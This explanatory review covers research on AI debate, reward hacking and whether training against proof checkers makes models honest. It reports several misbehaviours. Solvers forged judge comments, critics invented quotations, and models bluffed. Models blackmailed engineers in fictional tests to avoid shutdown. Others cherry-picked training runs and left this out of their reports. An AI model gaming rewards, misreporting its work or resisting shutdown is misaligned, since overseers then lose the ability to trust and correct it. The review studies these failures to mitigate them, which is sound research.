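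### The tasks in three studies from 2026

Later researchers needed harder problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic for their main tests in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and added mathematics in a June update. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics throughout *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Marro and colleagues used mathematics questions written by AI models, with no trusted answer key.

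| Study | Questions | Stronger models | Judge | Source of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with over 700 mathematics problems added later | Models from the Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemini and Claude families | A smaller or older model from the same family | Hidden tests and answer keys |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answer key |
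| Marro and colleagues | 352 mathematics questions | Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | People with advanced degrees, or AI models | No key, only rulings on alleged errors |

### When a critic helps the judge

In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, a stronger model proposes a solution and a second copy of that model acts as critic, which may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The team also had the judge rule on the solution without any further argument.

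They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. The scores below come from the June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
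| Programming | Larger Qwen pair | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss pair | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Smaller Qwen pair | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Larger Qwen pair | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss pair | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Smaller Qwen pair | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly did better than both alternatives in the first three rows. Its false acceptance rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than consultancy's, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

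In mathematics, debate scored higher than consultancy for all three pairs, but it scored higher than the solution alone only for the larger Qwen pair. Much of debate's lead over consultancy arose because the proposer's extra speeches in consultancy lowered the judge's score for every pair. In transcripts from the less capable models, these speeches often persuaded judges to accept wrong answers.

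Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% of its correct verdicts under debate. This explanation fits the five pairs in the original study, but five are too few to establish a rule.

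The benefit of debate also depended on how good the judge was without help. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.033. Also simplifying the judge's instructions cut the lead to 0.019, a difference that could be chance. Debate's score barely changed, and the lead shrank because the judge did better without a critic.

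Scalable oversight needs weak judges that gain from strong critics, but a judge may simply be copying the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The team concludes that its judges were probably rubber-stamping the critics' answers to a large extent. Copying works well while the critic is honest, and nobody had trained these critics to mislead.

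A commenter on the June post objected to scoring with macro-F1 because it favors judges with more balanced verdicts. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of the answers at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The team responded by calculating balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, which is 50% for both of these judges. On mathematics, debate still led consultancy by 6.3 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.8 for gpt-oss. Its 2.3-point lead for the smaller Qwen pair could be due to chance.

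### Using debate to train a model

The models in those experiments had no opportunity to learn what persuades a particular judge. Training gives a model that opportunity, because it earns more reward for anything the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues studied this kind of training with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

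The team compared three sources of reward:

- **The judge alone.** The judge reads a solution eight times, and the reward is the share of its verdicts that accept the final answer.
- **The judge with a critic.** Before the judge decides, the same model in a different role argues against the solution. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r.
- **The answer key.** A program compares the final answer with the key, an approach known as training with verifiable rewards. This indicates roughly how well the other two could hope to do.

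| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

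Without a critic, the model learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It inserted comments written to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by the 60% point nearly all did. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

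To detect it, the team tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. Suppose the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones. The measure, called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

It equals 1 for a perfect judge and averages 0 for one that guesses. An invented example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers shows how it can fall while the reward rises:

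| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Late | 95 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Slower training may explain some of that difference. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Running the judge alone at the same slower pace would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

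The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself. The model learned to fool this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, much as rebuttals added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

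Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it a pair of solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before. In Theoria, dividing an argument into small steps helped checkers catch errors, but this result suggests that it can backfire when a model trains against the checker.

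#### The critic also learned to fool the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about the study, report that accuracy then collapsed. The team had to limit critics to 50 to 150 words, which could prevent them from explaining a subtle error. Even within the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and described flaws as catastrophic. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by another team on easier problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

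Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a dishonest critic, since developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But the same model plays both roles, so the model developers keep has also practiced misleading a judge. The experiment didn't test whether this practice affects the model's behavior on other tasks.

Another test suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem. A critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when the team used the answer key to reward correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

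### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

Answer keys will become harder to write as AI outperforms the people who write them. Marro and colleagues tried to compare models without an answer key. Each of eight models wrote a question and an answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The researchers dropped a question if another model could show that it was badly posed or that the answer supplied with it was wrong. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question could accept an answer or allege a specific error in it.

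Suppose an answer relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. The claim holds for every n up to 39, but a critic can point out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge can confirm this with one multiplication, without following the rest of the answer. Critics could also object that an answer skipped an important step or was too unclear to check.

A panel of models ruled on each allegation. If they didn't all agree, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. An answer counted as correct if no allegation against it succeeded. The human rulings took about 90 hours in total.

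The resulting ranking of the eight models correlated well with their results on three mathematics contests, at 0.82 to 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). This is only modest support for the method, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible mathematics test would separate them. Weak models could also replace the human judges, which is more relevant to oversight. The ranking stayed almost the same even when GPT-3.5 made the rulings.

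Without an answer key, a wrong answer counted as correct if no critic noticed the error. To find such errors, Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers that had survived criticism and addressed the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. For pairs of leading models, the contradiction rate was at most 0.4%. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that both models make, and leading models may well share mistakes.

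### Judging scientific claims instead

Someone judging a dispute about mathematics can often work through the disputed step, while someone judging a dispute about facts may have to decide which side to believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One claim was about whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was a supersonic airliner in commercial service or a prototype on a test flight. A judge who doesn't already know the answer can't work it out by reasoning alone.

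Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, one true and one false. The 507 human participants were split across several versions of the experiment, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table compares some of the judges' accuracy before and after.

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
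| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people in debate, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are larger than chance would normally produce. But the human gain is smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below 50%. If everyone had guessed at random after reading the debate, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and the final score was less than eight points above that.

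These results don't prove that debate works better for mathematics than for science. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose. The AI judges in the table also knew most of the answers beforehand, so debate had more chances to mislead them than to inform them. But the pattern is what one would expect if debate works best when the judge can check an objection. Developers shouldn't assume that a model that judges mathematical debates well will also judge disputes about facts well.

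### What answer keys miss

Most of these experiments score the judge only on whether its verdict on the final answer is correct. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A judge who rejects the answer because of the method is marked wrong. To get the verdict right, the judge has to work out the fraction independently, which is harder than spotting the mistake. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, since debate is supposed to let a judge settle a question by examining one flawed step.

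Elasky and colleagues found examples of this in trial debates and at first left mathematics out of the study because of them. In one, a proposer answered a problem about inequalities correctly but never justified the crucial claim about which sequence was the extreme case. The critic accepted the claim and checked the arithmetic. In another, a proposer answered 300 to a puzzle about sharing candy among 25 students. The critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different. Grading by the answer key would count the first debate as a success and the second as a failure, though the critic was careless in both.

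The judge may also know the answer already. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues that followed Cotra's sandwiching proposal. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions and the model is right on 75% of every kind of question. The person scores 65% by guessing the rest, while the simple strategy scores

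0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

The person and the model together do better than either alone, but the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. As models improve, people will know fewer answers that the models don't, so this advantage will shrink.

Experiments are more convincing when the judge can't do the task alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but scored 0.906 as a judge with a critic's help. The results from Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge are useful evidence for the same reason. Their normal judge, which could solve two thirds of the problems, is less like a person overseeing a superhuman system.

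Problems may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a judge may recognize the answer instead of being persuaded by the debate. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems they had kept out of their own training, but the models may have seen those problems earlier, and outsiders can't check because the problem set is private. Newly written questions, such as those of Marro and colleagues, reduce this risk but are less likely to have reliable answers.

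Even established answer keys contain mistakes, as the physicists found with TheoPhysEval. Elasky and colleagues dropped several collections, including the mathematics set OMNI-Math, because too many answers were wrong. They also audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged a problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a value for each day in a range, including both end dates. January 1 to 10 should give ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge was scored as wrong for accepting it.

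Faulty answer keys are especially harmful to experiments on debate, because a critic can win by pointing out that correct code will fail a faulty test. In the team's earlier runs on BigCodeBench, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% without it. The team traced the difference to faulty tests and unclear instructions rather than to debate itself.

### Faults in a 940-page proof

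In an unplanned test on November 20, 2026, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours. According to Torres, Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned.

Much as in Marro and colleagues' protocol, AI models flagged specific possible errors and people decided which to take seriously. This was a more realistic test than a contest problem because the argument was new, very long and too difficult for most mathematicians to judge quickly. The draft had only just become public, so the models' training data probably didn't include discussion of its faults.

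One case can't provide an error rate, and nobody has counted how many false alarms the models raised, how many readers found nothing, or how many faults remain undiscovered. Vakil's note doesn't establish whether the reported problems can be repaired. Masullo was trying to write a correct proof, whereas a hostile AI could put its errors where critics are least likely to look.

The case also shows why scoring a proof by its final answer works poorly. The Lean proof released the same day established that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true for Dirichlet L-functions. A grader who checked only whether the hypothesis was true would have marked Masullo's conclusion correct and given the readers no credit for finding faults in the argument.

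## Does training against a checker make a model honest where there is none?

Developers use answer keys and proof checkers to train models as well as to grade them. This training with verifiable rewards is now a standard way to teach models to reason. Supporters of formal mathematics hope that a model rewarded only for valid proofs will learn to reason carefully and keep doing so in medicine or policy, where no checker can reject a bad argument. But the model may learn only to produce answers that pass a checker and, without one, may produce answers that please whoever reads them.

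There is strong evidence that models learn to exploit flawed checkers when trained against them. For example, Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to forge comments from its judge. Training against a perfect checker plausibly avoids this, because there is nothing to exploit, but researchers have tested this much less. Neither claim implies that training against a perfect checker makes a model honest, and most of the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't by itself.

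### What a perfect checker does not reward

Suppose that a model in training submits this file:

```lean
/-- A new result. I am certain of it and used no earlier work. -/
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The kernel accepts the proof, so the model gets the reward. The first line is a comment, which the kernel never receives. The model would get the same reward with a truthful comment or none, so training does nothing to discourage the false claim that the result is new.

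The reward also doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A valid proof earns the same whether the model was sure of it or expected it to fail. If the model can't find a proof, admitting this earns zero. Submitting a guess earns no less than that, and has a small chance of being right by luck.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this kind of scoring makes models overconfident. Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer, and to subtract a penalty called the Brier score:

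reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the average rewards on a question the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, with "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

| What the model does | Reward of 1 or 0 | Reward with the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses and claims to be 90% sure | 0.10 | −0.63 |
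| Guesses and claims to be 10% sure | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under the usual reward, guessing beats admitting ignorance, and a false claim of confidence costs nothing. With the penalty, guessing still pays slightly, but only if the model says how unsure it is. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, which maximizes p², and then stating the true chance that the answer is right, which makes the other term zero.

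Not every penalty for misplaced confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence loses 0.69 on average and gains only 0.5. It would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions. The confidence gap in the table is the average difference between how sure the model says it is and how often it is right.

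| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Confidence gap | Accuracy elsewhere | Confidence gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The usual reward narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the trained task because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. We can calculate these figures by adding the gap to the accuracy, since the model was overconfident both before and after training. On the other questions, confidence rose by as much, also to near-certainty, but accuracy hardly changed.

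The mathematics result is more direct evidence on whether careful reasoning carries over to other subjects. After training with the usual reward on 15,000 mathematics problems, the model's Brier score on other subjects rose from 0.46 to 0.49, where lower is better. The change is small and comes from one small model. But a good answer key is close to a perfect checker of final answers, and training against it made the model's confidence slightly less trustworthy elsewhere. Damani and colleagues also cite work from 2025, including OpenAI's, in which reasoning models made more false statements than the models they started from.

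A proof checker could support the better reward too. Developers could have a model predict whether the kernel will accept its proof, and penalize it for predicting badly. The model would then learn to state its confidence correctly, because the reward would cover confidence as well as validity. The lesson would probably carry over only in part, since a gap of 0.21 remained on unfamiliar questions even after Damani and colleagues' training. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

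### When one answer pays without a check

Many real checkers can confirm one answer but not its opposite. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what models learn from rewards from such checkers.

In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. One program should find the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time, but it computes a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input that exposes the mistake, such as a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, for which the program returns 7 instead of 9. Or it can answer "correct", which earns a reward without any check. They call it a bluff when the model answers "correct" for a buggy program.

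Let b be the reward for answering "correct" and r the reward for answering "buggy" with an input that the checker accepts. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt receives pr on average, while a bluff always receives b. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b. With p = 0.7, r has to be at least 1.43 times b.

That comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. Each time the model learns to say "correct" about one of those, it becomes more likely to say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov used a common training method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. They show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs exactly when

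p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b)

The symbols other than r and b have these meanings:

- p̃ is the model's success rate at finding valid inputs, counting most heavily the buggy programs on which it still wavers between the two answers.
- κ is the pull from the correct programs.
- Wₜ measures how much the model wavers on the buggy programs. It is the sum of h(1 − h) over those programs, where h is the probability that the model answers "buggy". Wₒ is the same sum over the correct programs.
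- c is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on a correct program.
- s is how strongly an update from a correct program shifts the answer on a buggy one, compared with an update from another buggy program.

In an invented case with ten programs of each kind, s is 1 and c equals b. If the model calls buggy programs "buggy" half the time and correct ones "buggy" 20% of the time, then Wₜ is 2.5, Wₒ is 1.6 and κ is 0.64. With a success rate of 0.7, r has to be more than 2.34 times b for the next step to increase honesty. Once the model calls correct programs "buggy" only 1% of the time, κ falls to 0.04, and r only has to be more than 1.49 times b. A run can therefore become less honest at first and recover later under the same reward.

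#### Runs that stayed honest and runs that collapsed

Most of the experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts, rules and a goal, and outputs "derivable" if it judges that the goal follows from them or "underivable" if not. A program can check either answer, because the model can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that follows. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the unchecked answer about programs. They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles for which the model output "underivable".

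The table shows what happened to a model with 3 billion parameters whose success rate p was 0.77 at the start.

| pr/b at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Every run collapsed into bluffing |
| 0.93 | One of two runs fell and then recovered to at least 60% honest |
| 0.95 | All four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% |
| 1.07 | Both runs dipped slightly and ended at least 94% honest |

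The recoveries at 0.95 occurred because the model got better at the honest answer. Its success rate rose to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1 before bluffs had replaced the honest attempts, and this is the race in the paper's title. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but the model earned nothing extra by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs that started with pr/b below 1, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. With the real checker, five ended at least 60% honest (most of them after a steep fall), two collapsed, and two ended in between.

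A larger reward for the checkable answer doesn't always help. When pr/b was 3, two programming models found most of the bugs but accepted only about half of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a high reward and cutting it once the success rate had risen worked better.

Rewards for admitting ignorance can go wrong in the same way. On grade-school mathematics problems, a model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong answer. It would have been right about 70% of the time if it had answered every problem. It kept answering when the penalty was about three points, but learned to say "I don't know" to nearly everything when the penalty was about nine. Penalizing mistakes discourages guessing, but too large a penalty teaches the model to claim ignorance falsely.

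Some of the runs used a reward close to Lean's, which gave credit only for valid proofs or valid lists and zero for an unsupported answer. The model stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout those runs. This is the most direct evidence here that training against a sound checker doesn't teach bluffing, though it comes from one small model on one artificial task. The conclusion also depends on what the checker covers, since agents have had Lean tasks accepted through loose definitions even when the kernel worked correctly.

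None of these runs tested whether honesty carried over to tasks without a checker. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty on new puzzles of the same kind, in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

#### What remained after a collapse

A model that calls every puzzle derivable may have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, or may have kept it and stopped reporting the result. Bottman and Oblomkov tested which was true with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe before training and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given a random pair of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still held the information even though their answers no longer reflected it.

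This is encouraging for supervisors who hope to look inside a model instead of relying on its answers. But the probe's scores for underivable puzzles had drifted upward, so at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. To set a new cutoff, a supervisor would need some puzzles with known answers, which may not exist in a field without a checker.

### Whether training carries over to other behavior

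Even within mathematics, learning to solve problems correctly doesn't necessarily teach a model to admit when a problem has no answer. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding the models for declining them made them willing to decline again.

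Similarly, a reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the model's written reasoning describes how it got there. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparisons don't show that verifiable rewards caused the changes. Leaving reasoning out is also different from misdescribing it, but in both cases a supervisor who reads the reasoning learns less about how the model reached its answer.

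A more serious worry is that a model trained to earn high scores will misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with scores. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They rejected the hypothesis that training for ability had generalized badly, mainly because improvements from better safety training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models' behavior kept improving during it. They instead blame gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered models acting on their own. Claude's reinforcement learning also includes tasks that reward harmless behavior, so these results don't show what rewarding only mathematics and programming would do.

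Their attempts to fix the problem show that a good score on one test can mean little. They first trained an older model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas matched the improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although the conversations looked much less like the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit, probably because the advice taught it the reasons for good behavior, which apply in more situations than the test covers.

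Other training aimed at a model's values has also carried over to situations it didn't cover. In one experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents and fictional stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's principles, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten measurable faults, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer simulated conversations.

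Lindsey reports less success at the same company, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe the techniques that worked surprisingly well, while Lindsey was describing the usual difficulty. Both give reason to doubt that honesty will emerge from training on proofs, since even training aimed directly at good behavior often fails to generalize, and training on proofs isn't aimed at honesty.

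What a model learns from the same examples may also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but learned different values, because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. Similarly, a model that had learned to treat proofs as a matter of intellectual honesty might generalize better from training on proofs than one that had learned to treat them as a way to score points. Existing checkers would be enough to test this on two copies of a model with different earlier training.

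### Overstated results in AI research

Research reports are a good place to look for whether honesty carries over from checked tasks, because a model has to describe work that its reader can't easily check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved about 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's didn't improve performance.

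Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. The models' records show that both recognized the problem. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Fable's report mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own.

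The reports also made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned the human method from its training data, and it based its own on a partial version of that method without saying so. A check of each sentence might have found little to reject in these reports, because they misled readers mostly by omission.

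Critics of verifiable rewards would expect this behavior, but the test doesn't isolate its cause. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The models had also learned from human writing, in which researchers sometimes oversell their work, and from ratings by people who may prefer confident reports.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better than Epoch AI's models. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, the system noticed its own fabrications and didn't exploit loopholes in its task. Epoch AI's models had a numerical score to beat, which may have encouraged gaming, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote papers for experts to grade. The models, instructions and supporting software also differed, and each study covered only one or two projects.

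A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Developers could take two copies of the same model and train only one further on proofs that a kernel checks. They would then ask both to report on research that had mostly failed, and count how often each model left out the failures. A third copy, trained on the same proofs but also rewarded for describing its own work accurately, would show whether honest reporting has to be rewarded directly.
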